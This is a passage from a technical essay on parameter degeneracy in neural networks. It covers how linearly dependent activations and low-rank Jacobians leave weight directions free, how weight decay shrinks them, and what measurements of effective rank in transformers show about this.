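With v = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the weights can move by 10. Weights are usually much smaller than that, so the direction is free for most purposes.

Requiring that the weights can move by about 1 gives the cutoff that Bushnaq and colleagues use, which is √ε on the combination's root-mean-square size. They call this size an eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue of G is its square. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the cutoff on the eigenvalue is therefore 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻².

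Downstream sensitivity can be higher or lower than assumed. If the output changes ten times as much as the pre-activation, the permitted distance in the example falls from 10 to 1. If the neuron is off whenever the combination is nonzero, small changes have no effect on the output.

The permitted distance also shrinks when many neurons move at once, because their combined loss must stay within the same tolerance. Suppose 100 neurons each feed a different output and all move by t along the same c. The behavioral loss is 100t²v, so each neuron can move by only 1. If all 100 feed the same output with the same sign, their effects add before squaring, so the loss is 10,000t²v and each can move by only 0.1. When the dependence is exact, there is no limit on how far the neurons can move along c, however many move at once.

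The average can also be small when the effect on rare inputs is large. A combination that equals 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest has v = 10⁻⁶, the same as in the example. Moving the weights by 10 keeps the behavioral loss within 10⁻⁴ but changes the output on that one input by 10.

### New inputs can break the dependence

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that activations can be linearly dependent across the training data but not across other inputs. On those other inputs, the "free" weights may affect the output. Suppose the third input of the small network comes from a sensor that fails and reads 0, so the input (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0). With the original weights the output is still 4, but adding 1,000 times (1, 1, −1) to the weights of neuron 1 changes it to 1,004.

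The count of free directions is still correct, because it refers to the chosen data. The objection matters to anyone who discards the free weights as noise and then uses the network, or an explanation of it, on other inputs.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that trained networks can be very sensitive to input changes orthogonal to the subspace containing the training data. In their setup, gradient descent trains only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, and all training inputs lie in a linear subspace. The gradient for a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component orthogonal to the subspace, and the orthogonal component of the weights keeps its random initial value throughout training. If the subspace has half as many dimensions as the input space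 and half of the neurons are active, then with high probability the output changes at a rate of at least 0.35 per unit of distance in some direction orthogonal to the subspace.

They also proved that moving along a single direction outside the subspace can reverse the network's classification of any input inside it, though the distance needed depends on the input. The proof requires many more unused input dimensions than hidden neurons, which they describe as a technical limitation. In an experiment without that restriction, they trained a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Starting from smaller first-layer weights made the network harder to fool with changes outside the 32 dimensions but made almost no difference for changes inside them, as one would expect if the leftover initial weights caused the sensitivity.

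### Weight decay and how much it removes

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that training often includes weight decay. Rotating the coordinates of a layer doesn't change the total squared size of its weights, so the penalty acts on the free component as it does on any other. The training loss doesn't counteract the penalty on this component, so it shrinks toward zero. The network's output then doesn't depend on variation in a direction that was absent from the training data.

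With plain gradient descent, we can work out how fast this happens. Let η be the learning rate and ρ the strength of the decay. The gradient has no component along c, so each step multiplies the component of a neuron's weights along c by 1 − ηρ. After T steps, the fraction left is

$$(1-\eta\rho)^T \approx e^{-\eta\rho T}.$$

Melamed and colleagues proved that their upper limit on the network's sensitivity outside the subspace shrinks by exactly this factor.

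Without weight decay, the component doesn't shrink. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, proved that first-layer weights on input directions absent from the data, such as the corner pixels of MNIST, go to zero if and only if training includes weight decay. They also found that training on small random batches tends to shrink weights on inputs that vary but don't help predict the target. It doesn't shrink weights on the unused directions, because every batch gives a gradient of zero there. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) instead attributes the sensitivity to finite training and large initial weights, and argues that the unused component vanishes at convergence. But plain gradient descent never moves this component, so longer training can only make it smaller relative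 to the other weights.

The first layer of a language model is a table with one row of weights, called an embedding, for each token. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector of activations that is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. If a token never occurs in the training data, its activation is always zero. This is a linear dependence with a single term, so the token's whole row is free.

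In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined such rows in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with a public training corpus. They found 251 rows shorter than 10⁻⁶, and none of their tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the corpus. 250 of them had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², close to what the decay formula predicts. Every token that did occur in the sample had a row of length 0.11 to 0.60.

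They also trained small models for 3,000 steps with 500 tokens that never appeared. The rows followed the formula to five significant digits, but this run was short, and the formula leaves 41% of the initial length. The fraction left depends on ηρ added up over all steps:

| Training run | Sum of ηρ | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, about 1.2 million steps | about 26 | about 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Small model, 3,000 steps | 0.9 | 0.41 |
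| Further training of a released model, 1,000 steps | at most 0.002 | at least 0.998 |

The last row has the settings Liu and colleagues used to adapt released models to new languages. If further training of this kind uses a narrow set of texts, many directions that the model's original training relied on may become free on the new data, but their weights will hardly shrink and will still matter on the original kind of text.

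Decay also has less time to act in hidden layers. Activations change during training, so a dependence may appear late, and only the steps after it appears count toward T.

Suppose decay in the small network acts only on the hidden weights' component along (1, 1, −1). With no decay, the output on the broken-sensor input (1, 0, 0) is 4. If 41% of the component is left, the output is about 2.8. If decay removes the component completely, the hidden weights become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and the output is 2.

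In this case, the undecayed network gives the better answer. Its output is the same as when the sensor works, because its weights on the third input happen to be zero. Decay spreads the weights over all three inputs, so the failure of any one of them changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues present the removal of unused components as an example of how weight decay improves generalization. Decay does prevent large, arbitrary responses to new inputs, but whether the network responds correctly depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

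### Where the decay formula may not apply

The embedding rows are an easy case for the reply, because each dependence involves a single activation. Most large models are trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and applies weight decay as a separate step. Rescaling has no effect on a gradient that is always zero, but it can move the weights along the free direction when a dependence involves several activations. Suppose a neuron's gradient in the small network is proportional to (2, 1, 3), which has no component along (1, 1, −1). AdamW's first gradient step has nearly the same size for every weight, so it is proportional to (1, 1, 1), which does have a component along (1, 1, −1). Decay still pulls the weights' component in that direction toward zero, but later steps can keep adding to it. To measure how much remains, one could train a network with AdamW on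 inputs with a known dependence of this kind and track the component.

Liu and colleagues note that the embeddings in the language model OLMo 2 are exempt from weight decay. In other models, the input table is also the output table, and its rows for unseen tokens are not free, because the model uses them to compute the probability of every token. In their survey, none of the 101 models with a shared table had near-zero rows for tokens that ordinary text can produce, while 67 of the 190 models with separate tables did.

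Normalization can undo partial decay. Many language models divide a vector by its root-mean-square size before using it, with a small constant, often 10⁻⁶, added to the mean square to avoid division by zero. If an embedding's root-mean-square size falls from 0.02 to 0.008, about the reduction in the 3,000-step run, its size after normalization falls only from 0.999 to 0.992, so the first layer that reads it responds almost as strongly as before. Decay noticeably weakens that response only when the root-mean-square size before normalization gets close to 0.001.

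Even complete decay can cause problems if the unused inputs appear later. Some recent language models replace most of their attention layers with gated layers, which multiply what they have stored about earlier text by a function of the current token. If the token's embedding is near zero, the product is too, and repeated normalization can enlarge the gradient by more than 30 orders of magnitude. When Liu and colleagues trained one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text, the large gradients caused an overflow in gradient clipping, and the model learned nothing from the data in about 20% of the training steps.

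Weight decay also acts on directions that the data uses rarely. Suppose a direction has mean square v and the best value of the weight along it is w*. With squared error and plain gradient descent, training minimizes ½v(w − w*)² + ½ρw², so the weight settles at

$$w = \frac{v}{v+\rho}\,w^*.$$

For v = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, this is about 1/100,000 of the best value, even if the direction matters for the few inputs that use it. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports a related effect in language models trained on film reviews. Raising the decay strength from 0.1 to 1 worsened predictions of rare tokens but hardly changed the average training loss. A small weight along a nearly free direction is therefore not evidence that the direction is useless.

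Because the amount of decay varies so much, it is better to measure the remaining component than to assume it is gone. For an eigenvector c of length 1, the component is the vector Wc, which has one entry per neuron in the next layer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the simplest version of this measurement, the length of a token's input embedding, to find tokens that a model has hardly trained on. Replacing W with $W - Wcc^T$ removes the component. If the dependence is exact, this leaves every output on the data unchanged, so comparing the two versions' outputs on new inputs shows how much the free weights matter there.

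## How common linearly dependent activations are in trained networks

The 12-weight network has a linear dependence because its data was built with one. In trained networks, the number of dependences varies a lot with the type of network and the layer. Activations in the last layer of an image classifier can span very few of the available dimensions, while those in the main pathway of a language model span all of them. Most published studies report an "effective rank", which is not a count of dependences, so it helps to know what it measures before comparing results.

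### What an effective rank measures

An effective rank summarizes how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over directions. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of their sum. Researchers use several formulas:

- The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one.
- The participation ratio is $(\sum_i v_i)^2 / \sum_i v_i^2$.
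- The entropy rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. Some studies compute the shares from the singular values, which are proportional to $\sqrt{v_i}$.
- Other studies count the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%.

All of these can be low even when no direction has variance close to zero. The table compares two made-up sets of 100 activations with mean zero. In set A, one direction has variance 100 and the other 99 have variance 1. In set B, 50 directions have variance 1 and 50 have variance 0.

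| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 50 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 |
| Entropy rank, from eigenvalues | 19.7 | 50 |
| Entropy rank, from singular values | 88.2 | 50 |
| Directions for 90% of the variance | 81 | 45 |
| Linear dependences | 0 | 50 |

Set A has no free directions, but its participation ratio is below 4. Subtracting an effective rank from a layer's width therefore doesn't give the number of dependences. Results from different formulas aren't comparable either, since the same activations can give 2 or 88.

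### The last layer of an image classifier

The largest known source of linearly dependent activations in a classifier is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*. They kept training image classifiers that had already stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer features of images in the same class moved closer to their class mean, and the class means moved toward equal distances from one another.

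If the collapse is complete, the number of classes sets a minimum number of dependences. Suppose a network has 10 classes and 512 features in its last hidden layer. Its feature vector takes only 10 different values on the training data, so the features span at most 10 dimensions and have at least 502 independent dependences. Each dependence gives every output neuron one direction in which its weights can change without affecting the outputs on the training data. With 10 outputs and no biases, this makes at least 5,020 independent directions in the 5,120-dimensional space of output weights.

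With biases, there are 513 activations, including the constant one. The vector of activations still takes only 10 values, so there are at least 503 linear dependences, which free at least 5,030 of the 5,130 parameters.

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 512 final features, has about 11 million parameters. The 5,020 free directions are a large share of one layer's parameters but less than 0.05% of the network's total.

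Training approaches complete collapse as a limit, so after a finite number of steps, the features of a class still differ a little. The Gram matrix then usually has small eigenvalues instead of zeros, and the number of dependences depends heavily on the tolerance. Suppose the features differ from their class means by a total mean square of 0.05, spread evenly over 502 directions, or about 10⁻⁴ per direction. All 502 directions count as dependences at a tolerance of 10⁻³, but none do at 10⁻⁵. A network can have zero training error with or without these dependences, so perfect accuracy doesn't establish that the output weights are free.

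Collapse also concerns the training images. Nothing forces the features of new images into the same 10 dimensions.

The argument doesn't guarantee any linear dependence when there are at least as many classes as features. In a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and only 768 features, so even complete collapse would not guarantee a dependence. Complete collapse also isn't possible in language models, because the same text can continue in several ways. The training error therefore can't reach zero, and the best features for a text depend on the whole distribution of next tokens.

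### Where a transformer's weights read activations

A language model's activations need to be measured at the right place. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which collects information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Both layers take a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and add their output to the stream.

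The counting rule from the previous section applies to activations that a weight matrix multiplies. In a standard block, there are three such places:

1. The normalized residual stream enters the first weights of the attention layer and of the feed-forward layer.
2. An attention layer has several parallel parts called heads. Their outputs, joined into one vector, enter the layer's output matrix.
3. The activations of the feed-forward layer's hidden neurons enter its second weight matrix.

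The outputs of the two layers are not on this list because no weight matrix is applied to them until they have been added to the residual stream.

### The dependence that LayerNorm creates

Part of what one finds at the first of these places comes from the architecture. Many transformers normalize the residual stream with LayerNorm, which turns a vector x into

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \bar x}{s} + \beta_i,$$

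where $\bar x$ is the mean of the vector's entries, s is their standard deviation, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. The differences $x_i - \bar x$ always add up to zero. Dividing each output by its $\gamma_i$ and adding therefore gives

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i},$$

which is the same for every input. If the next layer has biases, each of its neurons can add $t/\gamma_i$ to its weights and subtract $t\sum_i \beta_i/\gamma_i$ from its bias without any effect. If it has no biases, the direction is free only when the constant is zero.

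Because this works for every input, it is a symmetry of the architecture, and one should subtract it before attributing any degeneracy to the data. In a layer that reads 2,048 activations, it frees only about one parameter in 2,000. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proved the result as part of a larger theory of such directions. The paper also covers RMSNorm, which most recent language models use instead. RMSNorm divides activations by their root-mean-square size but doesn't subtract the mean, so it creates no dependence of this kind.

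Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked this on 14 trained language and vision models with 160 million to 35 billion parameters. They compared the direction of least variance after each model's final normalization with the direction the formula predicts. The cosine of the angle between the two was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models and at most 0.10 in the five RMSNorm models. The LayerNorm result is an identity, so the agreement mainly confirms that the measurement works.

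Subtracting the mean can change the result. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, the cosine was 1.000 with the covariance, which subtracts the mean, and 0.54 with the Gram matrix, which does not. The combination of outputs is constant in this model but not zero, so only the covariance detects it.

The same issue also affects their claim that training opens directions about a thousand times "deeper" than the one LayerNorm guarantees. In the first block of the language model Pythia-70M, they report a smallest eigenvalue of 0.00196 and a value of 2.40 along the LayerNorm direction. Their theorem implies that the variance along that direction is zero. They define the matrix without subtracting the mean, so the 2.40 is presumably the square of a constant that a bias in the next layer can cancel. The ratio then compares a small eigenvalue with a squared mean and is not evidence of how many dependences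 training created.

The remaining degeneracies that a search finds can also come from the architecture. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) found that the flat directions of a fine-tuned vision transformer were the LayerNorm direction and the freedom to rotate an attention head's internal coordinates. However, another vision transformer, trained from scratch, had a feed-forward neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed.

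### Exact zeros in the residual stream

Shirodkar and Narayanan also measured the residual stream after every block of the same 14 models. With sufficient numerical precision, they found no zero eigenvalues in any model.

A larger sample could not change this result, because adding inputs never lowers the rank. The sample size for the language models is unclear, because the method description gives 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text but the token-to-dimension ratios in the results table imply about 65,000. Both exceed the widest model's 5,376 dimensions, so full rank was possible either way. The sample size matters more for the small eigenvalues, which are underestimated when there are few tokens per dimension.

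When the residual stream has full rank, we can determine exactly how many linear dependences there are among the inputs to the weights that read it. Dividing a vector by its size neither creates nor removes a linear combination that is always zero. An RMSNorm model whose next layer has no biases therefore has no exact dependences among these inputs, as long as no $\gamma_i$ is zero. In a LayerNorm model, centering creates the only combination that is always zero before the $\beta_i$ are added.

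Low numerical precision can make nonzero singular values look like zero. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a relative precision of about 1%. When Shirodkar and Narayanan ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B in this format, the smallest singular value of the activations appeared to be zero after every block. In 32-bit arithmetic, the activations of both models had full rank. Summing the covariance matrix in 32 bits can cause the same error, because it hides singular values below roughly 3/10,000 of the largest. Some models have a few very large activations, which raise this threshold above many of the nonzero singular values, so their covariance matrices need to be summed in 64 bits.

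The paper reports one case of low rank outside the blocks. The vectors that enter the first block of DINOv3-ViT-L, a vision model, have rank 947 in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The later blocks fill the missing 77 dimensions.

Training doesn't seem to push the smallest singular values of the residual stream toward zero either. Near the start of Pythia-1B's training, the smallest singular value after the last block was about 12 times the smallest at the input. By the end of training, it was about 206 times as large. But these ratios don't correct for growth in the overall size of the activations, so they don't show that the variance became more evenly spread across directions.

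### Small variances in the residual stream and the layer outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, made the most extensive measurements of effective rank in language models. At each place they measured, they collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean and computed the entropy rank from the singular values. Five separate samples of 10 million vectors gave nearly identical results, with a mean of 2,523 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The table lists their values for the middle layers of each model, with the rank as a share of the width in brackets. The data is a mixture of English text, code and papers unless the table names another dataset.

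| Model | Width | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2,506 (61%) | about 90% | 3,611 (88%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
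| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Wang and colleagues summarize these results as about 60% for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. This summary fits GPT-2, Llama and the larger Pythia model, but not the residual streams of the Qwen models. Those have lower percentages than the attention outputs in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code.

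The two rows for Qwen3-8B come from the same weights. Its residual stream has an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on code, so the data accounts for the whole difference. As in set A, a few directions with very high variance can lower the entropy rank without bringing the variance of any other direction close to zero, so the difference does not show that code leaves another 1,140 directions unused.

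For a more direct measurement in Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues counted the singular values larger than 1% of the largest, which corresponds to variances above one ten-thousandth of the largest. All the singular values of the residual stream and the feed-forward output passed this cutoff, but only 74.7% of those of the attention output did. By this measure, about 1,000 directions in the attention output are nearly unused.

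An attention layer with a low-rank output can raise the effective rank of the residual stream if it adds variance in directions where the stream had little. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports such an increase at the layer it calls the bottleneck. Across Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B and three sets of test questions, attention raised the stream's effective rank by 5% on average (confidence interval 1% to 11%), and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 7% (2% to 13%). The intervals are wide, but the signs were the same in all six combinations of model and data.

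### Attention heads

The 1,000 nearly unused directions in Llama's attention output don't free any weights by the counting rule, because no weight matrix takes the attention output directly as input. The rule applies instead to the heads' joined output, which is the input to the output matrix. Wang and colleagues split the variance of the attention output into a part due to the heads and a part due to the output matrix. For the directions with the most variance, the spectrum followed that of the heads. The steep decline among the directions with the least variance came mainly from the output matrix, which shrinks some directions much more than others. The heads' joined output therefore has fewer near-dependences than the attention output, so the headline figure of 60% overstates the freedom in the output matrix's weights.

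Other measurements are made inside single attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can attend to. If the values satisfy a linear dependence, so does every weighted average of them, and these averages are the inputs to the output matrix.

*ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that most attention heads in the final layer of a pretrained model needed fewer than half of their dimensions to reach 90% of the total squared size of the value vectors. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found a low stable rank in all layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both for the value vectors and for the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token receives.

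Neither result comes close to showing a linear dependence. If 60 of a head's 128 dimensions account for 90% of the total, the other 68 share the remaining 10%, so each of them has, on average, about a tenth of the mean square of each of the first 60. The stable rank is even less informative, as set A shows.

### Hidden neurons of feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers hold most of a typical language model's parameters, and their hidden layers are usually wider than the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, each hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and takes 768 activations as input. Its pre-activations are linear functions of those inputs plus a constant bias, so their covariance matrix has at least 2,304 zero eigenvalues on any data.

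As in the 12-weight network, these zeros free nothing, because the next weight matrix multiplies the activations.

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, measured how much the nonlinearity changes the spectrum of the activation covariance. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and computed the covariance before and after the nonlinearity over every token in a batch. In GPT-2, the spectral entropy and participation ratio were higher after the nonlinearity, and the variance was less concentrated in the top directions. This held for ReLU and for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, although GELU ended with a higher participation ratio. The nonlinearity therefore removes most of the apparent redundancy, so measuring pre-activations will greatly overestimate the number of free weights in the next matrix.

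In earlier work, Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, tested whether wider hidden layers go unused. They trained Llama-style models of three sizes on web text, each with eight hidden widths from 1 to 8 times the width of the residual stream. They then fitted power laws to the ranks of the hidden activations:

| Model size | Exponent of the entropy rank | Exponent of the participation ratio |
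|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 130 million | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 250 million | 0.87 | 0.41 |

An exponent of 1 means the rank grows in proportion to the width. Doubling the width multiplied the entropy rank by 1.8 to 2.1, but the participation ratio only by 1.3 to 1.5. The power law fits the participation ratio poorly in the smallest and largest models, where it explains only about a quarter of the variation.

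Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with low variance, and that much of the added space is underused. The growth of the entropy rank matters more for counting free directions. If the added neurons were linear combinations of the old ones, they would add only zero eigenvalues, and the entropy rank would not keep pace with the width. Each added direction carries little variance, but apparently not zero, so whether it counts as free depends on the tolerance.

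### Deleting low-variance directions

One can also remove a direction from the activations and check how much the outputs change, instead of measuring its variance. If the direction is a unit vector c, removing it has the same effect on the next layer as removing the component Wc from that layer's weights W. The outputs should hardly change when the variance along c is small enough.

Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-variance directions of the activations at one place in Llama-3.1-8B at a time. They measured how many directions they had to keep to avoid 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting the whole activation to zero. They had to keep 39.1% of the directions in the attention output, 95.3% in the feed-forward output and 96.9% in the residual stream.

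The remaining 1% is a different amount of loss in each case, because zeroing the residual stream cuts off everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one attention output removes a single update and probably raises the loss much less. The residual stream was therefore allowed a larger absolute increase in loss, yet it still needed almost all its directions. Also, a model can have the same loss after directions are removed and still produce different outputs.

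*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses deletion to shrink a whole model. It measures the residual stream on a set of sample texts, rotates the coordinates to line up with the principal directions, and deletes the directions with the least variance, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation alone must not change the model's outputs. Shirodkar and Narayanan explain that SliceGPT moves LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights, leaving RMSNorm, which is compatible with rotations.

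Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters this way. Llama-2 70B and OPT-66B kept 99% of their performance on a set of tasks, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. These tasks are multiple-choice questions, so a model's probabilities can change considerably without affecting its score, as long as it still ranks the right answers first. The deleted directions can therefore affect the output without changing many answers, and the results are compatible with a residual stream that has hardly any free directions.

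Deletion is also a weak test of whether a direction is free, because it only moves the weights from their current values to zero. If a model's weights along c are already small, removing them does little damage even when c has high variance. The direction is free only if the weights can move along it by about 1 without much damage.

### Writing into low-variance directions

*AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), is closer to a direct test because it adds something to the weights. It is one of several methods that edit single facts in a language model by changing the second weight matrix of some feed-forward layers. Earlier methods of this kind tended to damage unrelated knowledge after many edits.

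AlphaEdit works in three steps:

1. It collects the hidden activations for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, which stand for the knowledge to preserve, and computes the matrix of their products.
2. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01 and treats these as the directions that the stored facts don't use.
3. It projects every edit onto those directions before adding it to the weights.

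If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, AlphaEdit's edit Δ would satisfy Δa = 0 for every stored activation a, which is the condition for a free direction from linear dependence. The edit can affect the new fact only if that fact's activation has a component along the eigenvectors with these eigenvalues, so the edit must stop being a free direction once the new fact is added to the data.

Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3 kept about 98% of its original performance on general language tasks after 3,000 edits, while models edited with the earlier methods had lost most of theirs. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers have many directions that barely matter for ordinary facts, and that changing weights along these directions does much less damage than changing them along others.

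The cutoff of 0.01 does not guarantee that these directions are free at every tolerance, though. If the eigenvalue is an average over the stored activations, the limit of √(ε/v) from the previous section lets a neuron's weights move by only 0.1 at the cutoff when ε = 10⁻⁴. Edits in the same direction add up, and the change grows with the square of their total length, so a thousand edits can do damage that a single edit does not.

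### Low variance and effect on the output

The measurements in this section all concern how much activations vary. The output also depends on how much the rest of the network amplifies that variation, so a direction with low variance is free only if it isn't amplified.

*ReasonCACHE* gives an example of a model responding to directions it rarely uses. The method teaches a language model to solve reasoning problems without changing its weights. It trains extra vectors, called a prefix, for the attention layers to read. The trained prefixes had 80% of their squared length outside the subspace that holds most of the model's ordinary values. The weights that read these directions have little effect on ordinary text, but the model's behaviour depends on them when a prefix is present.

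In Gemma4-E4B, a model for text, images and audio, Shirodkar and Narayanan found a direction in the residual stream with unusually low variance on text. The variance along it rose from 0.20 to 0.39 when they added images to the data, and to 0.54 when they also added audio. Someone who measured the model only on text could conclude that part of the space it uses for images and audio is unused.

The published figures therefore aren't enough to calculate how many free parameters a language model has. That calculation would require the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix at the three places where weights multiply activations, over a range of cutoffs, with a correction for how strongly the output responds to each neuron.

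## How low-rank Jacobians free weights, and how often they occur

In the small network, neurons 1 and 2 are on for the same inputs, and each has an outgoing weight of 1. When they are on, the output depends on their pre-activations, p₁ and p₂, only through the sum p₁ + p₂. Raising p₁ and lowering p₂ by the same amount therefore doesn't change the output, as long as neither neuron switches on or off. This freedom comes from how the rest of the network combines p₁ and p₂, so it doesn't require any dependence among the activations that enter the layer.

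### Each unused direction frees one weight per input

Take a layer with d activations that feeds m neurons. Suppose there are numbers $b_1, \dots, b_m$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i J_{ki}(x)\, b_i = 0 \quad \text{for every output } k \text{ and every } x \text{ in the data.}$$

Moving the pre-activations along b then has no first-order effect on any output. To move them that way, pick any d numbers $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and add $t\,b_i u_j$ to each weight $W_{ij}$. The pre-activations change by

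$$t\, b_i \sum_j u_j a_j(x),$$

which points along b on every input, although its size varies. The outputs therefore don't change to first order. Since u has d entries and all of them are arbitrary, each unused direction gives the Hessian d zero eigenvalues, as Bushnaq and colleagues show. If the layer has biases, the constant activation counts as one of the d inputs.

In a layer that takes 768 activations to 3,072 neurons, a linear dependence among the activations frees 3,072 directions in weight space, one per neuron. An unused direction among the pre-activations frees one direction per input, which gives 768 zero eigenvalues.

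The simplest case is a neuron that is off for the whole data set, since all derivatives with respect to its pre-activation are zero.

The Gram matrix of the Jacobians finds all the unused directions at once:

$$K_{ii'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_k J_{ki}(x)\,J_{ki'}(x).$$

As with the activations, $b^T K b$ is an average of squares, so it is zero only when the direction $b$ is unused. $K$ must be computed without subtracting the mean, because in a linear network the Jacobian is the same for every input, and subtracting the mean would leave a matrix of zeros and make every weight appear free.

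For a small but nonzero eigenvalue κ, the loss also depends on the activations. If b and u have length 1 and the Jacobian varies independently of the activations, moving a distance t raises the behavioral loss by about t²κv, where v is the mean square of $u\cdot a(x)$. With κ = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.01t² when v is 100 and 10⁻⁶t² when v is 0.01. A cutoff on κ alone is therefore reliable only if we know roughly how large the activations are.

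### The unused direction in the small network

All the outgoing weights in the small network are 1, so each entry of the hidden layer's Jacobian is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. On the eight inputs, the Jacobian is (1, 1, 1) twice, (1, 1, 0) twice, (0, 0, 1) twice and (0, 0, 0) twice. Its Gram matrix is

$$K = \frac18\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 2\\ 4 & 4 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 1.18, 0.32 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to (1, −1, 0). The layer has three inputs, so there are three zero eigenvalues in the Hessian. They correspond to adding any three numbers to the weights of neuron 1 and subtracting the same numbers from those of neuron 2.

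For example, suppose we add t to the first neuron's weight on x₁ and subtract t from the second's. On the input (1, 0, 1), the pre-activations become 2 + t and 1 − t, which still add up to 3. The first neuron's pre-activation reaches zero at t = −2, and the second's at t = 1. No other input gives a tighter limit, so every output in the data stays the same for t between −2 and 1.

Beyond t = 1, neuron 2 is off for (1, 0, 1) and can no longer cancel the growth of neuron 1. It also switches on for (−1, 0, −1). The outputs for both inputs are too high by t − 1. At t = 1.5, the behavioral loss is 2 × 0.25/8 = 0.0625.

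| Numbers added to neuron 1 and subtracted from neuron 2 | Range of t with the same outputs |
|---|---|
| t × (1, 0, 0) | −2 to 1 |
| t × (0, 1, 0) | −1 to 2 |
| t × (1, 1, −1) | unlimited |

The last row has no limit because it uses the linear dependence among the inputs, and the count for that source already includes it.

The output layer has no unused direction. Its only pre-activation is the output itself, so its Jacobian is always 1.

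### Why this freedom is weaker

A linear dependence lets the weights move any distance without changing the output, but an unused direction guarantees only that the first derivative is zero. In a ReLU network, the output then stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. The distance to that switch depends on the pre-activations closest to zero, so a single input out of a million can set the limit.

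With a smooth activation function, the output can start to change as soon as the pre-activations move along an unused direction. Suppose two neurons use GELU instead of ReLU, share the same incoming weights, and each have an outgoing weight of 1. Their derivatives are always equal, so (1, −1) is an unused direction. On an input where both pre-activations are 0, moving one up and the other down by 0.1 raises the output by 0.008. Moving them half as far raises it by 0.002, a quarter as much. The output changes with the square of the distance, so the loss grows with the fourth power of the distance.

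If the loss is exactly t⁴, the weights can move by 0.1 before the loss exceeds a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. In an ordinary direction, where the loss is t², they can move by only 0.01. By itself, the quartic direction counts as half a parameter in $N_{\text{eff}}$, where a fully free direction counts as zero. GELU behaves almost like ReLU far from the bend. With both pre-activations at 3, the same move of 0.1 changes the output by only 0.0003.

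The quartic growth is along a straight line. If other weights can cancel the squared term, there may be a curved path along which the output doesn't change at all. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore claim only that the zero eigenvalues "may not always" correspond to full degrees of freedom.

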